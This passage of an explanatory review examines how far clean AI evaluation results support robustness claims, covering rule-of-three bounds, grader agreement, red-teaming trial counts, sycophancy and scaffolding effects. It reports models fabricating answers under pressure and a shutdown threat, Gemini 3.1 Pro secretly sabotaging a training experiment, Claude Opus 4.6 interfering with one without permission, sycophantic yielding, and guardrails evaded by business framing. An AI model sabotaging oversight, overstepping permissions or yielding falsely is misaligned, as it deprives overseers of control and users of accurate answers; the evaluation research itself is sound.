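The other six models' rates rose by 21.5 to 42.8 points, while the two immune models stayed at or near the top, which supports the tiers. The researcher went further and described immunity as all-or-nothing and independent of subject. But GPT-4o's 95.6% on 90 questions means it invented four answers, so on a strict reading only Claude invented none in geography.

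GPT-4o's result also makes the explanation of the immunity less certain. Kumar had credited Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback guided by written principles, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro started with nearly the same accuracy as Sonnet 4.6 but fell by 16.2 points. But OpenAI did not train GPT-4o with Anthropic's method. In the earlier study, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, was among the eight that fell, though on different tasks.

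Other effects also changed with the subject. When the models first answered three real geography questions, their resistance at level 4 rose from 53.7% to 72.2%. When they first answered three real questions about drugs, resistance was 42.2%, compared with 70.5% without those questions. The researcher suggests that the drug questions put a model into the role of a helpful medical expert, who is expected to know. But the medical questions may also have been harder, since the 42.2% is for medicine, while the 70.5% is the average for medicine, law and technology. The shutdown threat at level 5 lowered resistance by 2.2 points in geography and by 25.7 points in the other subjects.

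### Zero failures in 14 answers

Only 360 of the follow-up's 5,470 evaluations were outside geography, and each published rate is based on few answers. A rate of 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. If every model answered the same number of questions at level 4, 14 is the smallest number that could produce both rates. The perfect scores of Claude and GPT-4o therefore probably mean 14 refusals out of 14.

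To see what a clean record of that length allows, suppose a model's true failure rate is p and its answers are independent. The chance that it gets through n questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%, since a model with any higher rate would be even less likely to produce a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

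For n = 14 this gives 19.3%, so a model that invents an answer to almost one question in five could still have produced the result. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

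| Clean record | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 answers (Claude and GPT-4o outside geography) | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 90 answers (Claude in geography, level 4) | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 129 scenarios (Opus 5 in a browser, with auto mode) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 520 prompts | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The choice of 95% is a convention. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound, which is 28% for 14 answers. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact expression over the shortcut because it allows this choice of confidence level. The bound must also be recalculated for each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for patients of a particular age or sex. Fourteen answers divided among medicine, law and technology leave about five for each field, and five answers without a failure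 give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate in that field.

GPT-4o failed on 4.4% of the geography questions and on none of the 14 questions about drugs and court cases. Even if its failure rate were 4.4% in those subjects too, it would have a 53% chance of answering all 14 without a failure. So the lack of failures is only weak evidence that GPT-4o is less likely to fail on drugs and court cases than on geography.

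Fourteen answers are enough to distinguish the immune tier from the vulnerable one convincingly, but too few to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 5 or 10%. If Claude had shared the vulnerable models' resistance rate of 57.1%, its chance of refusing 14 times in a row would have been 0.571¹⁴, or about 1 in 2,500.

All these figures assume independent answers, and the five identical scores of 57.1% make that doubtful. Five models with the same true rate, answering independently, would all get the same score out of 14 only about once in a thousand tries. More likely, all five models failed the same few questions, or the grader treated certain questions the same way whatever the model wrote. In either case, the 14 answers contain less information than 14 independent trials would.

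### When the graders disagree about what a failure is

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests that a reader of a report of no side effects should ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. In the follow-up, two graders did the looking. One was a program that searched each response for invented names, and the other was an AI model acting as a judge. The formula for κ, the measure of agreement that Kim used for the moral dilemmas, is:

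κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between graders (κ) was 0.402 in geography and 0.078 in the other subjects. If each grader calls half of the responses inventions, they would agree on 50% of responses by chance, and a κ of 0.078 corresponds to agreement on 53.9%.

A low κ can be less alarming than it looks when failures are very rare. Suppose two graders each flag 20 responses out of 1,000 and only one response gets both flags. They agree on 96.2% of the responses, but chance alone would give 96.1%, so κ is about 0.03. Kumar saw this effect when two graders searched the earlier study's responses for scheming, meaning strategic deception. They agreed on at least 91.6% of responses for every model, but κ was near zero for nearly all the models. Rarity doesn't explain the κ of 0.078, though, because the judge counted about 30% of the responses at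 level 4 as inventions.

The researcher used the judge's verdicts for medicine, law and technology, reasoning that the program's patterns came from geography and missed the way models invent drugs. That is plausible, but such a low κ can't show which grader was right. If the judge caught only half of the inventions, zero recorded failures in 14 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% instead of 19%. Another problem is that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two immune models, carried out the experiment. The researcher argued that a fixed program did the scoring, with no AI model involved, but this doesn't hold for the subjects where the judge's verdicts replaced the program's.

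### How many trials for which claim

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model fails at a rate p and that it fails at half that rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by

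Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rate in question is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench gives Λ = 0.073 and so cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. If it is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the clean run is barely evidence at all. Kaur's table of claims includes these numbers of trials:

| What a clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
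| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model that fails at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A model that fails once in a hundred questions has an 87% chance of answering 14 questions without a failure. No number in the table corresponds to immunity, because the required number of trials grows without limit as the failure rate approaches zero.

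Kaur criticises people who conclude that clean results are worthless. Such results are strong evidence against fairly common failures. A run of 520 prompts with no failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by a factor of nearly 14, and a run with one failure still favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7. That single failure would refute immunity, but it would still be evidence that the rate is low. For most practical purposes the rate is what matters, and 520 clean trials can support the claim that it is below 0.6% on this kind of prompt.

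A clean result is also evidence of robustness only if the test can make a vulnerable model fail. Kaur therefore wants testers to try each attack on a model known to be vulnerable and to estimate how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, testers can't use it to distinguish them. The Compliance Trap experiments do well by this standard, because several other models regularly invented answers to the questions that Claude declined.

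Near-copies of a question provide less information than new questions. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 90 questions provide roughly as much information as 47 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3.3% to about 6%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a full statistical model where the grouping is strong.

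### Kinds of pressure that nobody tried

More trials of the same kind lower the bound on the failure rate only for that kind. Suppose 95% of the requests an agent will receive resemble the test and 5% do not. Its overall failure rate is 0.95a + 0.05b, where a is the rate on requests that resemble the test and b is the rate on the others. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a is at most about 0.03%, but b could be as high as 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.03%. A million trials without a failure would lower that only to 5.0003%. Kaur states the general result that, without some assumption linking the test to the place of use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use.

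That assumption may be hard to defend. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Most of those users were not attempting an attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

Tests also sample few wordings of the pressure, and the follow-up used only one at each level. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tried twelve independently written ways of pressing a model to accept a false answer. The average rate at which three small models accepted the false answer varied by 13 to 29 points depending on the wording.

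Guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model, can perform much worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it outperformed Qwen3Guard on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy also varied by only 1.0 point across seven instruction templates. Young took this stability as a sign that the model had learned general concepts of safety, which is hard to reconcile with its result on the new prompts.

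The gap has several possible causes. The guardrails may have seen the public prompts in training, but Young says the study can't prove this. The new prompts may also just be harder, since Young wrote them with attacks in mind that seemed likely to succeed. Harmless prompts, which a guardrail should let through, also made up a larger share of the public set, which had hundreds of them, than of the new set, which had only 10. This difference probably accounts for most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap, because that model passed 97.3% of harmless prompts but blocked just 21.8% of harmful ones overall. It can't explain Qwen3Guard's gap, because that model blocked 82.0% of harmful prompts overall.

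A model's immunity also may not carry over to its successor. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in short scenes where a user pushes for something over four turns, such as agreement that 5 × 9 is 54. Parikh wrote three scenes first and six more later, and ran each one twice per model. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation on held their position every time, until Claude Opus 5.5 gave way in three of its 12 runs. Two of those runs used a scene where a nursing student wants to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop. Parikh counted an apology for having warned the student as giving way, but concedes that many readers would find the apology reasonable.

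All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way in the same scene on both runs, and seven of them gave way in no other new scene. Without that scene, those seven would have had no failures on the new set. Even a model with no failures across all nine scenes would have been tested only briefly. Its eighteen runs would put an upper bound of 15% on its failure rate if they were independent. But a model's two runs of a scene ended the same way at least 90% of the time, so the effective number of runs is closer to nine, which raises the bound to 28%. These bounds apply to scenes like Parikh's, which Parikh chose partly because models disagreed on them.

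Defences that their developers reported as nearly unbreakable have repeatedly failed against tests designed specifically for them. A model can likewise look robust because testers developed the scenario on a different model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for harmful behaviour by AI agents. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an upcoming training experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one. The other ten models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs.

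Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in character between the models. They had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate in another model may mean only that they hadn't found the version that would work on it. They add that 20 runs per model are "not enough to rank models by rate". Zero failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% in this exact scenario. The zeros for Opus 4.5 are somewhat better evidence than the others, because the researchers had tried to find a version that would make that model fail. The zeros also cover only secret interference. Claude Opus 4.6 never interfered secretly, but in 13 of its 20 runs it interfered with the experiment without permission and told the team.

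## How a model's competence and certainty on a task affect its robustness

Differences in failure rates between tasks would matter less if people could predict them. According to the competence explanation, they can, because a model is robust on the tasks it does well. Its ordinary accuracy on a task therefore indicates how much rewording or pressure it can withstand there. The certainty explanation applies the same idea to single questions. Under this explanation, a model changes its answer where it was already uncertain, so a task with many such questions produces more failures.

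### Consistency and accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue for the competence explanation. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They asked each question in 24 configurations, for a total of 129,600 answers. The configurations combined two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and three noise conditions. The prompt either had no noise, had its spaces replaced (with tabs, for example), or had a random string added at both ends. They measured robustness by output consistency, the share of questions on which all 24 answers agree.

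A linear fit of consistency against accuracy had a slope of 1.05 and explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on competence at the particular task and only weakly on the model itself. They expect models to become robust without special effort as they master more tasks, and suggest that researchers could spend less time measuring robustness.

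Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. If a model's answer to a question changes, at least one of its 24 answers must be wrong, because two different answers can't both be right. A model with accuracy a can therefore be inconsistent on at most a fraction 24(1 − a) of the questions, so a model with perfect accuracy must be consistent on all of them.

To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare each model with a random baseline, the consistency it would have if its errors were independent. Under this baseline, a model with accuracy a has an a²⁴ chance of giving 24 right answers in a row.

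| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 76% | 79% |
| 97% | 28% | 48% |
| 94% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.5% |

On IMDB, where the models' accuracy was 95–97%, they were consistent on 81–94% of the questions, compared with a baseline of 33–54%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, they beat the baseline by 62.9 points on average.

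But a model can easily beat the baseline, because its errors aren't independent. It tends to fail on the same hard questions in every configuration. A model that always gets the same 94 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other six has 94% accuracy and perfect consistency, 77 points above the baseline. So beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on particular questions, which would happen whether or not competence makes a model more robust to rewording.

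Consistent failure also raises a model's robustness score on ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite to support their case. ToRR scores robustness by how little a model's marks on a question vary. On ToRR's FinQA dataset, Llama 3.1 8B got 4% of the questions right and had the highest robustness score of 14 models. The correlation between accuracy and robustness across those models works out at −0.11, or 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. On WikiTableQuestions, an easier dataset in ToRR, the correlation is 0.98.

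### Mixing easy and hard datasets

The figure of 92.4% also depends on which datasets went into the comparison. The share of variance that a line explains is

1 − (typical miss)² / (overall spread)²

If consistency has a standard deviation of 30 points across all the models and datasets, and the line typically misses by 8.3 points, the line explains 92% of the variance. If the same line missed by just as much on a group of datasets where consistency had a standard deviation of only 10 points, it would explain 31%.

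The six datasets differed greatly in difficulty. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy. So the fit is good mostly because all nine models were consistent on easy datasets and inconsistent on hard ones. This task effect is enough to refute the idea that a model has one fixed level of consistency, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the better of two models at a task is also the more consistent one.

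The link is weaker when models are compared on the same dataset. On IMDB, the models differed by at most two points in accuracy but by 13 points in consistency. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had nearly equal accuracy, about 94%, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than both, at 88%, but its 70.4-point lead over its baseline implies a consistency of about 75%. With 100 questions per dataset, a gap of around 20 points is too large to attribute to chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention the gpt-oss pair and accept that models can differ in inherent robustness, though they consider the effect modest.

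Other studies found similar exceptions. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates (the share of answers that change when the prompt is reworded), even with the same model and task. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of perturbation lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 16 points on questions about vaccines, where its accuracy had been highest (69%), and by 10 and 11 points on two tasks where it had started at 54% and 50%.

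Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only mild changes to the prompt and left attacks to future work. Ding, Lui and colleagues had earlier studied attacks on image classifiers in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2018). They altered the look of two standard image collections without changing what the pictures showed, and trained classifiers on each version. Ordinary accuracy was about the same on all versions, but when they trained classifiers to resist attacks, resistance differed considerably between versions. So classifiers that were about equally good at telling apart the same objects could still differ in robustness.

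### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

If robustness followed from competence, newer and more accurate models should also be more robust. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using agents built from 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent repeated every task five times and was also tested with paraphrased instructions, simulated software faults and changed data formats. The overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

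Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Robustness had no systematic relation to GAIA's three levels of task difficulty. This seems to directly contradict the results of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

The two teams measured different things, though. Rabanser and colleagues define robustness to paraphrases as accuracy with paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that solves 40 tasks out of 100 with the original instructions and a completely different 40 with the paraphrases gets a perfect score, but it would do badly under the rule of 24 identical answers. Most of the models also scored close to the maximum for robustness to software faults and changed formats, which leaves little room for a relation with difficulty to appear. Both results can be right, because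 a harder task can make individual outcomes less stable without increasing the drop in average accuracy when the wording changes.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency between runs as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Some of the effect could also come from small models failing a task in every run.

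Agents' reliability also differed between the two benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, an agent that is reliable at open-ended research may struggle with structured customer service, and the reverse also happens.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat very high accuracy on a task as a sign that a model is ready to be used for it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, is relevant to this view. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants. Under the strict score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated runs. The lenient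 score requires only one success in four attempts.

The top five of 18 models answered 96–98% of single prompts correctly and reached 100% on the lenient score. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Weaker models had strict scores as low as 18.6%.

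Some drop is inevitable when the test requires many answers to all be correct. If a family takes four runs of each variant, or 16 answers, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The top models did much better, so their errors cluster, as errors did on IMDB. But a model with 97% accuracy could still fail at least once in about one family in seven, which matters to a company that needs an agent to get a routine job right every time.

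Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores overstate how often models fail at things people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. One could reasonably argue that these failures still fit the competence explanation, because the models haven't mastered vision and what people find easy is a poor guide to what a model has mastered. But this makes the explanation harder to use, since the models' accuracy was already above 95% and was little help in predicting these failures.

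### Stable averages and changed answers

A model's average change in accuracy can also hide large changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words made of random letters in front of questions from four datasets. They asked each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different batches of nonsense words. They then subtracted each question's accuracy without the nonsense from its accuracy with it. The average of these changes is the usual measure of robustness, while instability is the average of their absolute values. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% on one question and falls from 70% to 30% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 40 points.

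They also calculated the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most. Random variation alone would make this loss and the instability positive, so they estimated how large each would be if the nonsense had no effect, and subtracted that. These are results for MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting:

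| | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst-hit tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 lost more than twice as much on its worst-hit questions as GPT-5.5 did on its own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average barely changed, but it lost 15.9 points on its worst-hit questions. Small accidental edits can also affect individual questions without changing the average much. In tests for *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes such edits automatically, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model but left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged.

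The nonsense affected different questions for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so knowing which questions were affected for one model didn't help predict which would be affected for another. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs in half and compared the halves, the correlation averaged 0.73, which shows that the changes weren't just noise. This interaction between model and question means that a dataset has no fixed set of fragile questions that would make every model less stable.

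Zhang and colleagues found cases in which competence and instability rose together. After Google's Gemma 4 12B was trained to be an assistant, its accuracy on MMLU, an easier benchmark related to MMLU-Pro, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%. Its loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. This could be partly because a model that answers more questions correctly has more correct answers to lose. By contrast, GPT-4.1 looked very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because it got only 3.8% of them right.

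Letting a model reason through a problem reduced instability. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its loss on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning provided most of the benefit, and going from medium to high did not reduce this loss further.

### Undecided models

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's accuracy on a question was more likely to change if the model had been unsure of the answer. They measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers without the nonsense, so it is largest when the model is right half the time. When they used separate runs to calculate uncertainty and the squared change in accuracy, the rank correlation between the two was 0.21, about half of the 0.43 that they estimate was the most their noisy data could show. Using the same runs for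 both gave a correlation of 0.66, but chance fluctuations in those runs affected both quantities. Uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

The nonsense in these tests didn't argue for any answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied uncertainty under direct pressure from a user. They took multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business, and asked six open-weight models each question 100 times. From the share p of times that the model chose each option, they calculated the entropy:

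H = −Σ p log₂ p

If all 100 answers are the same, H is 0, and they call the model certain. A 90–10 split between two options gives 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. Next they had the model choose among four options, offered it a fifth that was always wrong, and asked it to decide between its own answer and the new one. They counted every switch as yielding, whether or not the first answer had been right. For GPT-5.4 they used 50 repetitions and 300 questions per subject to save money.

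The table shows how often some of the models yielded, in per cent, with the rate among certain answers in brackets.

| | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 (39.9) | 26.7 (26.2) | 12.4 (11.8) | 14.5 (14.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 (24.9) | 27.6 (24.3) | 9.9 (7.0) | 13.3 (10.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 (16.6) | 11.5 (9.8) | 7.1 (5.5) | 20.4 (13.9) |
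| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.1 (10.4) | 11.0 (10.9) | 7.8 (5.6) | 4.7 (4.9) |
| Average of all seven models | 31.3 (29.0) | 26.6 (24.5) | 12.6 (10.1) | 19.2 (16.2) |

Within a subject, models yielded on average 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when they were uncertain than when they were certain. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 on economics, which yielded 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain, although its overall rate of 9.9% implies that it was uncertain on only about 35 of the 844 questions. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a suggestion changes an answer only if it outweighs the model's lead on that question.

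Uncertainty explains the differences between subjects much less well. Gemma 3 yielded more than three times as often on diagnosis as on economics, and this hardly changes when the comparison is limited to answers it was certain of. Averaged across the seven models, the gap between the two subjects is 18.7 points among all answers and 18.9 among those the models were certain of. The models were most uncertain overall on business questions, but they yielded more often on both kinds of medical question.

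The more certain models were not more likely to keep their answers when someone objected. Without objections, Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time on about 90% or more of the questions, but it yielded to objections on 41.0% of those about diagnosis. Olmo 3.1 was uncertain on up to three-quarters of the questions in a subject, but yielded less often than Gemma in all four subjects.

Uncertainty does help to explain one reversal. GPT-5.4 yielded less often than Llama 3.3 in three subjects and more often in business. The rates imply that GPT-5.4 was uncertain on about 41% of the business questions and Llama 3.3 on about 8%. If GPT-5.4 had been uncertain as rarely as Llama, and had yielded at its own rates for certain and uncertain answers, its total would have been

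0.924 × 13.9 + 0.076 × 29.9 ≈ 15.1%

This is much closer to Llama's 13.3% than the actual 20.4% is. Llama yielded on 53.6% of its uncertain business answers, so with GPT-5.4's share of uncertain questions it would have reached about 28%. Which model looks more robust in business therefore depends heavily on how many questions each is uncertain about.

Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model yields on an answer it was certain of, and they attribute this to the training that makes models agreeable. They acknowledge that they didn't compare models before and after that training. Their measure of certainty is also coarse. A model that gives its preferred answer 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of repeating it in all 100 runs, and a more certain model is even more likely to do so. If the remaining probability goes to a single rival answer, the preferred answer's log-odds lead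 is ln 999, or 6.9. At 99.9999% the lead is 13.8, twice as large, but 100 runs will usually give the same result for both models. Guo and colleagues found that even models that were certain by this measure yielded more often when the new option was the wrong answer they had been most inclined to choose. Some of the 18.9-point gap between diagnosis and economics could therefore come from differences in certainty that 100 runs are too few to detect.

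## How answer format, wording and surrounding software change the result

A model's failure rate can change even when the questions stay the same, for instance if testers remove the answer options, reword the text or put other software between the question and the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured such effects in 60,112 scored responses to questions from four safety benchmarks. The six models tested were Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

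| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 800 | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that the user's stated views don't favour |

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times or give it tools. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results.

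Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that nobody could pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Gringras departed from the plan by adding a sixth model, and by adding the sycophancy items after noticing that the original ones tested factual knowledge. The sycophancy results cover only five models because an older Gemini model had answered the items meant for Gemini 3 Pro.

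| Share of safe answers | All four benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct use | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

### The same items with and without answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 items both with answer options and in their own words. This experiment also included factual questions about AI and general-knowledge questions from MMLU.

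| Share of safe or correct answers | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The difference for facts about AI comes from only ten items and could be chance. The other differences range from about 5 to 20 points and vary by model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with answer options and 60.0% without, while Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least sycophantic model with options, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic without them.

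The grader changed along with the format, so these differences reflect the whole measuring procedure. A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would have raised the open-ended scores even if the models had behaved identically. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but by the formula for clean records, the rate of lenient verdicts could still be as high as 9.5%, twice the BBQ difference. Opus 4.6 carried out the audit, and no person checked it independently.

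Programs that read multiple-choice answers can also misread them. In a side test, Gringras found that one such program had mistaken the pronoun "I" for the letter of an answer option. This error made two agent frameworks look 48 points apart on factual questions, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

The MMLU result has the opposite sign, possibly because recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. Some questions are also incomplete without their options. When Gringras excluded three questions that referred to their options, the MMLU difference in direct use fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

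### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. It handles a multiple-choice question in three steps:

1. The model receives the question and its options, with a general instruction to split the task into sub-questions.
2. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question.
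3. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

Under map-reduce, the answer options rarely reach the workers. Gringras recorded 723 calls and found options in half of the 150 inputs to the splitting step and half of the 150 inputs to the final step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. A BBQ question might offer "Robert", "Margaret" and "not answerable". A worker that isn't given "not answerable" may choose one of the two people, and the final call may repeat that choice. On questions where the passage didn't identify the person, DeepSeek gave biased answers 2.7% of the time in direct use and 28.9% under map-reduce.

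Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions this way.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
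| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options probably account for most of Opus's loss and little or none of Llama 4's. The added instruction may also have helped, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the options. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the losses, since scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when models reasoned step by step about an intact question.

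Removing the answer options raised BBQ scores in the format experiment but lowered them under map-reduce. A plausible reason is that the AI judge in the format experiment graded free text as it stood, while the final map-reduce call had to turn free text back into one of the original options. Gringras leaves the cause open. The 7.3-point drop is a real loss for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it doesn't measure how much less safe the models would be in an ordinary conversation.

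### Opposite effects behind an average near zero

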